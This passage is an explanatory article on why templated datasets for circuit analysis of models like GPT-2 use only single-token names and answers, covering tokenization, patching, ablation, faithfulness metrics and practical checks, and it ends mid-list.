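# Single-token names and answers in templated datasets for circuit analysis

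## Background: template prompts, tokens and how a circuit is measured

Circuit analysis studies how a language model produces one particular behaviour. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by reverse-engineering their internal computations. A researcher picks a narrow task, such as ending a sentence with the right name, and looks for the circuit, which is the subset of the model's components and connections that carries out the task. The search needs many prompts that pose the same task and differ only in known ways, so researchers usually use a templated dataset, made by filling the slots in a few fixed sentences with words from lists.

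For years researchers have included in those lists only words that the model handles as a single unit, called a token. This makes the experiments much easier to run, but it also limits which names and facts a circuit study can cover, and occasionally which models. The restriction comes from how text splits into tokens and how researchers measure a circuit.

### How text becomes tokens

A tokenizer cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary before it reaches the model. Much circuit work is on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its vocabulary was built with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a data compression algorithm in 1994. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted BPE for translation systems, which failed on words outside their fixed vocabulary. Names were a good part of the problem, making up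 21 of the 100 rare words they examined in German training text.

BPE starts by splitting every word of a training text into single characters. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs, merges the most frequent pair into one new symbol wherever it appears, and repeats. Each merge adds one entry to the vocabulary, and the number of merges is the only setting to choose. The toy text in the paper contains "newest" six times, "low" five times, "widest" three times and "lower" twice. The letters "e" and "s" occur together nine times, more often than almost any other pair, so they merge early, and "es" then merges with "t". After ten merges, "newest" and "low" are single symbols, while "widest" still consists of "wi", "d" and "est", and "lower" of "low", "e" and "r" (leaving aside a marker for the end of each word). Merges depend on frequency, not grammar or meaning, so frequent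 words become single symbols while rare words stay in pieces.

GPT-2's version of BPE works on bytes, so it can represent any string. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* describes a vocabulary that starts with 256 single bytes and ends with 50,257 tokens. Radford, Wu and colleagues stopped BPE from merging letters with punctuation, because it was creating separate vocabulary entries for "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". They still let a space merge with the letters after it, which shortened the encoded text considerably. " the store" therefore takes two tokens, " the" and " store", instead of the four it would take if spaces were separate tokens.

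Because of that exception, a word is tokenized differently with and without a leading space. GPT-2 has different tokens for "Mary" at the very start of a text and " Mary" in the middle of a sentence, and nothing in the vocabulary marks them as the same name. In the tokenizer documentation from Hugging Face, whose software most researchers use to load GPT-2, "Hello" is token 15496 and " Hello" is token 18435. A word can even be one token in one of these forms and several in the other, so whether it counts as "one token" depends on the tokenizer and on the form in which the word appears in the prompt.

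### The indirect object sentence

The standard example in circuit analysis is indirect object identification (IOI), a task from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper studies how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with " Mary". A person can solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the one that remains.

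Four positions in the sentence have labels that recur throughout the literature. "Mary" is the indirect object, or IO. "John" is the subject, and his two mentions are S1 and S2. The last token, " to", is END, where the model has to predict the answer. In GPT-2's encoding the sentence has fourteen tokens, counting the comma, with IO at position 2, S1 at 4, S2 at 10 and END at 14.

At END the model outputs 50,257 scores, called logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. They apply only to the next position, the fifteenth. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one. Because " Mary" is a single token, a researcher can mark the answer using these scores alone. If the name were three tokens long, they would cover only its first token. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of how GPT-2 small gets IOI prompts wrong, uses IOI partly because the right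 answer is one token.

The usual metric is the logit difference, the score of the correct token minus the score of a chosen wrong one. Suppose " Mary" scores 15.0 and " John" scores 11.5 at END. The logit difference is then 3.5, so the model gives " Mary" about 33 times the probability of " John" (*e* to the power 3.5). If a component detects only that a name should come next and raises both scores by 2, the difference is still 3.5.

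Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this measure to the alternatives for that reason, and also because the contributions of a model's components add up almost linearly in the logits but not in probabilities. They warn that when an intervention simply damages the model, all scores move closer together, which looks like an improvement if the model originally scored the wrong name higher.

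Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 across 100,000 IOI prompts, and GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. The indirect object's average probability was only 49%, presumably because "gave a drink to" can be followed by "the" or "her" as well as by a name.

### Intervening on the model

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. At each position in the sentence, an attention head brings in information from earlier positions. The vector of numbers that a head outputs at a position is one of the model's activations. Researchers find circuits by changing activations and measuring the effect on the logit difference.

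Activation patching replaces one activation with its value from another prompt. For example, a researcher runs the model on the altered prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is " John", and saves the output of one head at END. The researcher then runs the model on the original prompt and overwrites that head's output with the saved one. If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 1, the head carries part of the information about which name occurs twice. The test detects only what differs between the two prompts. A head that only signals that a name comes next has the same output on both, so patching it changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching in this direction shows whether an activation is necessary for the behaviour, while patching from the original prompt into the altered one shows whether it is sufficient to restore it.

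Mean ablation removes information, rather than swapping it, by replacing an activation with its average over many reference prompts. The average keeps only what those prompts share. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". These sentences have the same grammar as IOI prompts but no repeated name, and so no right answer. Averaging over ordinary IOI prompts would have preserved the fact that some name occurs twice, which the model needs to find the answer. They averaged each token position separately within each template, because the tenth token may be a name in one template and a verb in another. Setting activations to zero would have been simpler, but zero is an arbitrary value for a model that may rely on the usual size of its activations, and it gave them noisy results.

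Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated. For the Mary and John sentence, the researcher keeps the circuit's activations, mean-ablates the rest and measures the logit difference again. If it is 2.8 and the full model's was 3.5, the circuit has recovered 80% of the full model's logit difference.

### The circuit in GPT-2 small

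Wang and colleagues reported a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. Three groups form the main path. Duplicate Token Heads at S2 detect that "John" has occurred before, S-Inhibition Heads move this information to END, and Name Mover Heads at END then attend to "Mary" rather than "John" and copy it to the output. Three other groups support this path. Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads also detect the repetition, and Backup Name Mover Heads take over if the Name Mover Heads are ablated. Negative Name Mover Heads work against the path by lowering the score of the name they attend to.

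With everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, the circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56. This is the source of the often-quoted 87% faithfulness figure, which depends heavily on the measurement method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied the method for the same circuit. When they ablated the connections between components instead of whole components, keeping the circuit's token positions, the median score was well above 100%. When they ignored token positions and ablated at every one, the scores dropped.

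The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after taking percentages. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the percentage. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives substantially higher numbers. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2.25 for the model and 2 for the circuit, a score of 89%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. A prompt on which the model barely prefers either name can dominate the average when percentages are taken first, and Miller and colleagues found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

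An average can also hide how a circuit behaves on rare prompts. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored the same circuit at 0.956 under mean ablation, on a scale where 1 is the full model and 0 is a model with an empty circuit. The circuit preferred the same name as GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The model's errors are so rare on this task (225 in a separate test set of 26,000 prompts) that they barely affect an average. A high faithfulness score is thus decent evidence about how the model succeeds on typical prompts from the dataset, but weak evidence about anything unusual, including anything the dataset leaves out.

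Circuit researchers have long required every word that fills a slot in their prompts, and every answer, to be exactly one token. This rule, which the Mary and John sentence follows, explains much of what these datasets leave out. Wang and colleagues applied it to all their names, places and objects in 2022, and Zhang and colleagues still followed it in September 2026. It also limited Zhang and colleagues to one model, Llama-3.1 8B, for a subtraction task, because the tokenizers of Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 split numbers into digits, so an answer such as 47 is two tokens long.

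## Why every slot had to be one token

Three steps of a circuit experiment depend on how many tokens a word takes. Averaging activations over many prompts requires each position to hold the same kind of word in every prompt, which restricts every slot in the template. Patching an activation from one prompt into another requires the two prompts to line up, which restricts only the slots whose words differ between them. Scoring by logit difference requires one logit for the right answer and one for the wrong answer, which restricts only the words that can be answers.

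Names in IOI have to meet the requirements of averaging, patching and scoring, because they fill slots, change between the prompts of a patching experiment and serve as the answers. Places and objects, such as " store" and " drink", only have to meet the requirement for averaging. Scoring is the only step that requires exactly one token. Averaging and patching require a slot to have the same number of tokens in every prompt, and one is the easiest number to enforce.

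### Averaging by position

Counting from 0, as software usually does, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has " Mary" at position 1, the first " John" at 3, the second " John" at 9 and the last " to" at 13. If every name, place and object is one token long, every sentence from this template has 14 tokens. The name that opens the second clause is then always at position 9, and the final " to", where the model has to answer, is always at position 13.

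Now suppose that the tokenizer splits the name "Marisol" into " Mar" and "isol". Putting Marisol in Mary's place makes the sentence 15 tokens long and moves everything after the name one place to the right:

| Position | Sentence with Mary | Sentence with Marisol |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | When | When |
| 1 | Mary | Mar |
| 2 | and | isol |
| 3 | John | and |
| 4 | went | John |
| 5 | to | went |
| 6 | the | to |
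| 7 | store | the |
| 8 | , | store |
| 9 | John | , |
| 10 | gave | John |
| 11 | a | gave |
| 12 | drink | a |
| 13 | to | drink |
| 14 | (none) | to |

A position-wise average over these two sentences mixes the second " John" with a comma at position 9 and the final " to" with " drink" at position 13. The shorter sentence has no token at position 14.

Mean ablation should remove the identity of the names and keep what all the sentences share, but it fails to do this when the sentences are misaligned. Suppose a head's output can be summarized as one number, 10 at any name and 0 at any punctuation mark. If every sentence has a name at position 9, the head's average there is 10, and ablating the head preserves the fact that a name is present. If a quarter of the sentences contain a two-token name like Marisol that shifts a punctuation mark into position 9, the average drops to 7.5, a value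 the head never produces on a real sentence. Ablating the head then also weakens the signal that a name is present. A researcher who sees the logit difference fall could wrongly conclude that the head tracks which name occurs twice.

The mixture at position 13 does more direct harm because the researcher reads off the answer there. After "gave a drink to" the model predicts a recipient, while after "gave a drink" it may well predict " to". Activations averaged over both push the model partly towards the wrong kind of word. The faithfulness score relies on the same averages, so it is distorted too.

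Adding a filler token at the start of the shorter sentence fixes this case, because everything from " and" onwards lines up again. This works only because the long name occurs once. If the subject's name has two tokens, each of its two mentions adds an extra token. When the ends of the sentences are aligned, the words between the mentions are off by one position and the words before the first mention are off by two.

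### How the IOI sentences were made

Wang and colleagues drew names from a list of 100 English first names, and places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. The only reason they gave for keeping every word in these lists to one token was that the sentences would then line up when they computed mean activations. Their logit difference also needs one-token names.

These words fill 15 templates, each in two versions, one naming the indirect object first and one naming the subject first. Only 100 names form 9,900 ordered pairs, so the 30 sentence patterns give 297,000 combinations before the places and objects vary.

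One-token words align the sentences within a template but not across templates. For example, "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" and "The store John and Mary went to had a drink. John gave it to" come from different templates. Both have 15 tokens, but the second " John" is at position 10 (counting from 0) in the first prompt and at position 11 in the second, which has the full stop at position 10. A third template, in which John and Mary "were thinking about going to" the store and John "wanted to give" the drink, has 20 tokens, with the second " John" at position 13.

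Averaging within each template avoids this problem, but to describe one circuit for all the templates, Wang and colleagues referred to a few tokens by role instead of by position number. Besides IO, S1, S2 and END, they named S1+1, the token right after the subject's first mention. S1+1 is " went" in the Mary and John sentence and " and" in the version that names John first. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, call this partial alignment, in contrast to the full alignment of a single-template dataset. They note that these five roles were enough to build a faithful circuit, and developed the idea into a general method for prompts of uneven length.

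The roles also rely on names being one token long. In the IOI circuit, Previous Token Heads copy information about the subject onto S1+1, and Induction Heads at S2 attend to that position. If the subject were Marisol, split into " Mar" and "isol", S1+1 could mean either "isol" or the word after it, and S2 could be either piece of the second mention. Researchers would have to choose these positions before running the experiment, and the choice could affect which heads appear to matter.

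Prompts with equal token counts can still differ in word order. The two versions of each template swap the indirect object and the subject's first mention, so Haklay and colleagues treated them as two datasets with separate labels. Putting both names under one label would have mixed signals from the indirect object with those from the subject.

### Patching between two prompts

A head's output over a prompt is a table with one row per token position. Patching copies a row from one prompt's table into another's, usually at the same row number. If the first prompt contains Mary and the second contains Marisol, which takes more tokens, copying row 9 replaces the head's output at the name " John" with its output at a comma.

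The two prompts in a pair must be the same length, but that length can vary across the dataset. If both are set in a "shopping centre" instead of a "store", the extra token shifts both equally and does no harm. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) says that applying its method to a new task requires a corrupted partner for each prompt, which must have the same length, differ by only one or two tokens and lead to a different answer. Its example for factual recall pairs "Paris is the capital of" with "Rome is the capital of", so only the two city names need to have the same number of tokens.

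Wang and colleagues relied on such pairs for path patching, which they used to find the IOI circuit. Path patching changes only the route from a head to a chosen later component, such as the input of a Name Mover Head, whereas ordinary activation patching changes everything that depends on the head. The researchers paired each IOI sentence with a copy that had three random names in place of the original ones, and ran the model on both. They then reran the original sentence with the chosen head's output taken from the copy and every other head frozen at its original value, and recorded what reached the later component. In a final run, they inserted the recorded value and measured the new logit difference. They averaged the results over more than 200 pairs. The template, place and object stayed the same within each pair, so only the names had to match in token length.

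Two prompts can have equal length and still have corresponding names at different positions. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues swapped the first two names, so that the sentence began "When John and Mary", and patched the outputs of the S-Inhibition Heads from the swapped sentence into the original. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99. This was strong evidence that these heads mainly signal where the subject first appeared, because the subject was the same in both sentences.

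If we swap Marisol and John in the same way, both sentences have 15 tokens, but position 3 holds " and" in the original and " Mar" in the swapped version. A patch at that position would therefore pair activations from different words, while a patch at END would still pair the right tokens. How strictly the names' token counts must match depends on where the researcher patches.

### Scoring the answer

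A logit difference needs one logit for each of the two answers. " Mary" and " John" each have a logit, but "Marisol" does not, because it is not a single token under the split we assumed. Its first token, " Mar", has a logit, but any other name whose first token is " Mar" shares it.

This restriction covers both the right and the wrong answer, which in IOI are the indirect object and the subject. Hanna and colleagues say that a new task should need only one run of the model and that its correct answer should "ideally" be a single token. For the capital cities, they would subtract the probability of Italy from that of France, both of which are single tokens. The word "ideally" allows longer answers, but their method does not include a way to score them.

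### Years in two halves

Hanna and colleagues studied sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a two-digit number greater than 32. They filled the noun slot from a list of 120 nouns for things that can last, such as "war", "dynasty" or "pilgrimage".

GPT-2 encodes a year like 1732 as two tokens, "17" and "32", but encodes the most common years, such as multiples of 100 and most years of the twentieth century, as one. The dataset excludes these single-token years. The year 1700, for example, is always one token in ordinary text, so GPT-2 would never have seen "17" followed by "00" as a way to write it. A test that counted "00" as a possible answer would include text that does not occur. The dataset also excludes the highest and lowest remaining start year in each century, so that every sentence has at least one right and one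 wrong completion. This leaves 768 of the 900 years from 1000 to 1899.

Each of the three steps benefits from this choice. Haklay and colleagues note that all sentences in the dataset have the same number of tokens, and that each position plays the same role in every sentence. For patching, the researchers replaced the last two digits of the start year with "01". If the start year is 1732, this changes only position 7, from "32" to "01". The two-digit endings also make scoring simple, even though a question can have many right answers. For 1732, the researchers added up the probabilities of the endings from 33 to 99 and subtracted those of the endings from 00 to 32. This score can range from −100% to 100%, and GPT-2 averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences.

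Tokenization also shaped their follow-up tests. One prompt was a list of evenly spaced years, "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17", and they varied the spacing to keep the single-token 1700 out of the list.

Haklay and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.0% on the task for Llama-3-8B, a much larger model from Meta, against 100% for GPT-2 small. Llama-3-8B's tokenizer splits a four-digit year into its first three digits and its last, so 1732 becomes "173" and "2", but the prompt ends with the two-digit token "17". Haklay and colleagues presume that the model has never seen such a token followed by another two-digit token, and they found that it produces whitespace instead of an ending. The same model correctly completed 71.7% of the IOI sentences that name the indirect object first, so the setup as a whole was not at fault. The result does not show that Llama-3-8B cannot compare years.

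Adapting the prompt to end in "173" and ask for one more digit would change the task. The model would choose among ten endings instead of a hundred, and for a start year of 1732 only the digits 3 to 9 would be right. A tokenizer that suits one arithmetic task can make another unworkable, since the closely related Llama-3.1 8B was the only model on which Zhang and colleagues could run their subtraction task.

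### Acronyms made from two-piece nouns

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "The Chief Executive Officer (" with "CEO". To their knowledge, this was the first circuit study of a behaviour that takes several tokens to produce. They wanted each letter of the acronym to be a separate prediction and the capital letter of each word to have its own position.

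The researchers therefore chose nouns that GPT-2 splits into exactly two tokens, the first being a space and a capital letter. For example, "Cane" becomes " C" and "ane". Of the 6,775 common nouns on a public list, 381 (about 6%) qualified. The acronym had to be three tokens, one per letter, which ruled out common combinations such as "ABC" that GPT-2 encodes as one token. Of the 17,576 possible three-letter combinations, 2,740 split into separate letters. The researchers then excluded those containing X, Q or U, since few common nouns begin with these letters, which left 1,154. They then describe sampling from 152 acronyms, so the size of the final pool is unclear.

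From these lists they built 800 prompts, such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (" with the answer "WVZ". They chose unusual combinations of words because GPT-2 could have memorized well-known acronyms such as CPU. In every prompt, the three capitals are at positions 1, 3 and 5, the rest of each word follows its capital, and the opening bracket is at position 7. The model predicts the acronym's first letter at the bracket, then the second and third at positions 8 and 9, which hold the first and second letters.

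This layout let the researchers patch cleanly. To study the third letter, they could change "The Cane Knee Lender (CK" to "The Cane Knee Tandem (CK", because "Lender" and "Tandem" both split into a capital and a remainder. The layout also let them average a head's attention over the whole dataset to see which positions it attended to. They found heads that attend from the most recent letter, or from the bracket, to the capital of the next word, and named them letter mover heads.

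The acronym and greater-than studies excluded single-token words and years, which an IOI dataset would keep. Like IOI, they used a known token split that is the same in every prompt. They also required the split to be the one GPT-2 receives in ordinary text. A researcher could force "Name" into " N" and "ame" by feeding the model those two tokens, but the result would describe how the model handles an input it almost never receives.

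### Which restrictions the model imposes

Averaging and patching need matching positions only because pairing tokens by position number is convenient. Wang and colleagues took the outputs of the S-Inhibition Heads from sentences with longer openings and patched them into ordinary IOI sentences. END comes later in the longer sentences, so the patch has to pair tokens by role. The distance between the subject's two mentions stayed the same, and the logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57.

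García-Carrasco and colleagues also tried made-up words, each a capital letter followed by one to three random lowercase tokens. Although these words vary in length, the researchers report the same results as with real nouns. This suggests that the two-token rule made their experiments easier without creating the circuit they found, but the evidence isn't conclusive because they give no separate figures for this test.

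Without fixed positions, researchers have the added work of locating each role in each prompt, deciding how to handle words that split into several tokens, and averaging only over tokens that play the same role.

The model predicts only the next token, which limits scoring and explains why the restriction on answers has outlasted the one on prompts. Haklay and colleagues' method can handle phrases of different lengths inside a prompt, but their test of gender bias in Llama-3-8B still used 32 professions of one token each. The model is given a sentence about, say, a doctor and a nurse, and has to complete "The pronoun she refers to the". The two professions are the possible answers, and the score is the difference between their logits.

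The greater-than prompt avoids the limit by supplying "17", the first of the end year's two tokens, so the model has to produce only the second. Hanna and colleagues also tested GPT-2 without the "17". The next token could then be a two-digit century or a whole four-digit year, and they had to count both as valid if they were not too early. By that count, valid continuations received 94% of the probability that GPT-2 gave to its top 100 tokens. But a "17" after "from the year 1732 to the year" counts as valid even though the model might go on to write 1720.

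The acronym study could not use this shortcut because the researchers wanted all three letters, so each answer required three logit differences, taken at three positions. For each letter, they put the correct earlier letters in the prompt and subtracted the highest logit among the wrong capitals from the correct letter's logit. The difference averaged 2.22 over all letters and prompts.

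## Choosing and checking single-token words

Since a word can be one token in one form or for one model and several in another, a researcher has to check each word as it will stand in the finished prompt, for every model in the study. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw up a list of candidates for each slot. It should be longer than the dataset needs, because the later steps only remove words.
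2. Put each candidate into the sentence where it will stand and encode the whole sentence.
3. Keep the candidates that occupy exactly one position.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the tokenizer of every model in the comparison, and keep only the words that pass each time.
5. For words that serve as answers, check that the logits in the score belong to the form that the prompt calls for, including its leading space.

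Most mistakes come from encoding the word on its own at step 2 or from skipping step 5. These errors rarely stop the code from running, so it helps to know how to recognize them in the results.

### Encoding the word in its sentence

An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, studied how first names affect language models' answers to questions about social situations. They mention that GPT-2 splits "Nancy" into "N" and "ancy". The first piece is printed without a leading space, so this is how the name is split at the very start of a text. In "When Nancy and John went to the store", the name follows a space, and " Nancy" may be encoded differently. To find out whether the name can go into an IOI dataset, a researcher has to encode " Nancy" with GPT-2's tokenizer.

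A word can be tokenized quite differently with and without a leading space. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Farther" at the start of a text into "F", "art" and "her", but " farther" inside a sentence is one token. Testing words without the space therefore rejects some usable words, and a researcher who expects to lose words may never notice that the list is shorter than it needs to be. The test can also accept unsuitable words. GPT-2's vocabulary contains fragments such as "ancy" because they end longer words, and these pass the test without a space even if they split into several tokens with one. Sentences containing such a word have more tokens than the others.

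Much circuit research uses TransformerLens, a software library that Neel Nanda wrote for reverse-engineering models like GPT-2. Its function `to_single_token` takes a string and returns the number of the matching token, or stops with an error if the string is more than one token. `to_str_tokens` returns the tokens as text. In *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, the reference page for the library's main class, the developers warn that mistakes are easy to make because the result depends on whether there is a preceding space and whether the first letter is a capital. If `to_single_token` stops with an error on "Nancy", the researcher still has to try " Nancy", with the leading space.

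Comparing whole sentences avoids having to think about the space before a name. The Mary and John sentence has 14 tokens in GPT-2. The researcher replaces "Mary" with a candidate and encodes the sentence again. If it still has 14 tokens and the other 13 are unchanged, the candidate is a single token. Both sentences go through the same code, so anything the tokenizer adds at the front appears in both and doesn't affect the comparison.

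The sentence should be tokenized whole because tokenizing its parts separately can give different tokens. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), which contains the library's source code, notes this and recommends looking at the tokens when in doubt. Guidance, a library for controlling what language models generate, has an example in its documentation page *Token healing*. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes ":" as token 25 but "://" as the single token 1378. A script that encodes ":" and "//" separately and joins the results gives the model a sequence that the tokenizer would not produce from the full text.

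Encoding many prompts at once can hide a word that takes more than one token. Given a list of prompts, the library's `to_tokens` function pads the shorter ones to the length of the longest, by default on the right, so the output is a regular table even when the prompts differ in length. With one "Marisol" among a thousand Mary and John sentences, the other 999 would end in a padding token. Code that reads the logits at the last position would then read them after the padding instead of after " to". Counting the padding tokens is not a reliable check. If a tokenizer has no padding token or beginning-of-text token of its own, the library uses the end-of-text token for both, so the count can include a token that belongs at the front. It is safer to encode the prompts one at a time and compare their lengths.

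### Scoring the form the prompt calls for

If a prompt ends in " to" with no space after it, the answer token needs to begin with a space, as in " Mary". TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* uses a prompt in which John and Mary go to the store, ending with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". The code looks up " John" and " Mary" with `to_single_token` and subtracts the " Mary" logit from the " John" logit, which gives 4.276. When John is the giver instead, the correct answer is " Mary", and the same subtraction gives −2.738.

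If the code had looked up "John" and "Mary" without the space, both may well have been single tokens, so no error would have appeared. The logit difference may even have looked reasonable, because a language model tends to treat different written forms of a word as similar. For example, Calvin University's teaching notebook *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* multiplies one vector with the vectors of all 50,257 tokens in a vocabulary, and the ten best matches include four forms of "her" and four of "she" that differ only in spaces and capitals. If a model raises the logit of "John" along with that of " John", the difference between the two wrong tokens can be positive, so a positive difference doesn't prove that the researcher scored the right tokens.

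Printing the model's top predictions with the library's `test_prompt` function is a better check. The example in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.utils module* uses the prompt "Why did the elephant cross the" with the answer "road". The function adds the missing space and ranks " road" third, with a probability of 3.51%, behind " ground" and " tree". All ten top predictions begin with a space, so a researcher who had scored the form without one would see the mismatch. The function also accepts answers of several tokens, whereas `to_single_token` stops on them, so the researcher has to read the line that shows the tokenized answer to notice them.

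A prompt that already ends in a space causes the reverse problem. A script can easily produce one by cutting "John gave a drink to Mary" just before the name and leaving the space behind. GPT-2 then encodes that space as a separate token. In Guidance's example, ":" is token 25, while ": " is tokens 25 and 220, where 220 is the lone space. Ordinary text almost never has a lone space token followed by "Mary", because the tokenizer puts the space inside the name's token. Adding a space to the answer does not help, because the text then has two spaces before the name.

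By default, `test_prompt` adds a space to the start of any answer that lacks one, without checking how the prompt ends. If the prompt ends in a space, it therefore scores the answer with two spaces before it. The problem shows up as a last prompt token that is only a space, often with an oddly low rank for an answer that should be easy. Ending the template at " to" and putting the space in the answer fixes this.

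### The start of the text

The first word of a prompt has no leading space. In a template such as "John and Mary went to the store, and John gave a drink to", the subject appears first as "John" and then as " John". These are different tokens in GPT-2, so a name that is a single token in the middle of a sentence may be split into several tokens at the start.

A name at the start of a template has no leading space. Even if the name is a single token with or without the space, its later occurrence is a different token. This changes the task, because part of the IOI circuit detects that a token has occurred before. A weaker result on such a template might reflect the missing space rather than anything about names. Starting the template with a word such as "When" or "Then" avoids the problem. The alternative is to test every name in both forms and report results for that template separately.

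Many models also expect a special beginning-of-text token in front of the prompt. TransformerLens adds one by default, even for models such as GPT-2 that were trained without one. Its developers do this because attention heads often attend to the first position when no other token is relevant, and information about the token there is lost. A researcher who turns the special token off therefore has another reason not to put a name first.

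The extra token shifts every position by one. Counting from 0, the second " John" in the Mary and John sentence is at position 9 without the beginning-of-text token and at 10 with it. A researcher who patches position 9 in a prompt with the extra token changes the comma before " John", so the patch seems to have little effect where the literature reports a large one. In a plot of all positions, the pattern appears one position to the right of its labels.

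Published position numbers are ambiguous for the same reason. The indirect object is at position 2 and the final " to" is at position 14 whether one counts from 1 without the extra token or from 0 with it.

Functions that search for a token's position are easy to misuse. In TransformerLens, `get_token_position` finds a given token in a string, and by default it adds the beginning-of-text token to that string first. If a researcher searches for " John" in the fragment " John gave a drink to" and adds the result to the length of the first clause, the sum will be wrong. The first clause, "When Mary and John went to the store,", has nine tokens, so the sum should be 9. But the function returns 1 instead of 0, because the extra token is at position 0, and the sum is 10, the position of " gave". The developers advise turning the extra token off for any fragment, and they trace most off-by-one errors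 to this setting. The function also returns the first match by default. When searching for the subject of an IOI sentence, the first match is S1, so a researcher who wants S2 has to request the last match.

### Tokenizers that treat the space differently

These rules need adjusting for other model families. BERT, a Google language model, uses WordPiece tokenization, which drops spaces and instead marks the pieces that continue a word, so BERT has no separate form of "Nancy" with a leading space. An and Rudinger report that BERT encodes the name as one token.

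Llama 2's tokenizer adds a space in front of any string it encodes. Testing "Mary" without a leading space therefore gives the result for the middle of a sentence, so a script that omits the space and fails on GPT-2 can appear to work on Llama 2. The script goes wrong on text that should directly follow other characters, such as the last two digits of a year.

*I blame the tokenizer* (2024) gets around the space that the tokenizer adds to the start of a string by putting a globe emoji in front of the text. The code encodes the combined string, confirms that the first two tokens are the added space and the emoji, and deletes both. This leaves the encoding the text would have in the middle of a string. Without such a step, a script that takes the first token of each encoded answer may pick up the added space every time and subtract its logit from itself. A logit difference of exactly zero on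 every prompt is a good sign of this error.

The TransformerLens developers warn that Llama-type tokenizers can encode the same text differently depending on whether the tokenizer adds the beginning-of-text token itself or a researcher adds it by hand. They leave the token off by default for the BLOOM models, and their code has special cases for the OLMo, Qwen3 and Phi families. Researchers comparing models should print the first few tokens of one prompt for each model, using the same code as the experiment.

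### One IOI dataset for four models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for finding circuits in four language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. For its IOI task, Mueller and colleagues extended the word lists of Wang and colleagues, using ChatGPT to generate new words and checking them by hand. The resulting dataset has 43 templates, 166 common English first names, 319 everyday objects and 247 places. They confirmed that each name was a single token in the sentence "I am {name}" for all their models.

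This probe puts the name after a space, which is the right test for any template where the names follow a space. It would miss a name that the tokenizer splits only at the start of a template. Testing the names in the real templates would take little more computation. Putting each of the 166 names in each of the 43 templates gives 7,138 sentences per tokenizer, and no model has to run.

Mueller and colleagues report the single-token check only for names. To find circuits, they pair each prompt with a copy in which a third name replaces the second mention of the subject. The rest of the prompt is unchanged, so checking the names is enough for patching. Someone who reuses the dataset to average activations by position would first have to check the objects and places too, or group the prompts by length.

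The benchmark divides the templates and words into four disjoint groups, for training, validation, a public test and a private test, so a method that has merely adapted to certain names or sentence patterns gains no advantage on the test sets. But each group is small. If the names are spread evenly, a group has about 41 of them, which form some 1,700 ordered pairs, whereas the 100 names used by Wang and colleagues formed 9,900. Since each group yields 10,000 prompts, the average pair of names appears about six times, with different templates, objects and places.

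Another MIB task uses multiple-choice questions that list four options on separate lines, such as "D. brown", and end with "Answer:". The letter has no space before it in the list, but the expected continuation is " D", with a space. Copying the letter from the list into the scoring code would therefore select the wrong token.

### Why the list shrinks with every model

A name stays on a shared list only if every tokenizer encodes it as one token, so adding a model can remove names but never add any. For example, BERT encodes "Nancy" as one token, but GPT-2 splits it at the start of the text, and An and Rudinger report that RoBERTa splits it the same way. A study comparing the three models on prompts that open with a name would have to drop "Nancy".

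The number of names lost depends on how much the vocabularies overlap. Suppose there are 200 candidates and four tokenizers that each encode 150 of them as one token. If the 150 are the same for all four, the shared list has 150 names. If the names each tokenizer splits are unrelated to those the others split, about 63 remain (200 × 0.75⁴). If each tokenizer splits a different 50, none remain. Real vocabularies are likely to be closer to the first case, because the usual algorithms merge frequent strings and the most common English names are frequent in almost any training text. Vocabularies will still differ on less common names because their sizes and training texts differ, so the shared list loses the rarer names first.

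A shared list gives every model the same prompts, so a difference between their circuits can't come from the names. Separate lists would keep more names for each model. Mueller and colleagues started from more candidates, so their shared list is longer than the original 100 names, even though each name had to be a single token in all four tokenizers.

### What a dataset's description should state

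Small gaps in a description can leave readers unsure which prompts a result comes from. In Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, an account of a competition built on MIB, the IOI test sets have 1,000 prompts each, while the benchmark's own paper has 10,000 prompts in every split. The competition may simply have used a subset. A good description should state:

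- the models whose tokenizers the researchers used for the check
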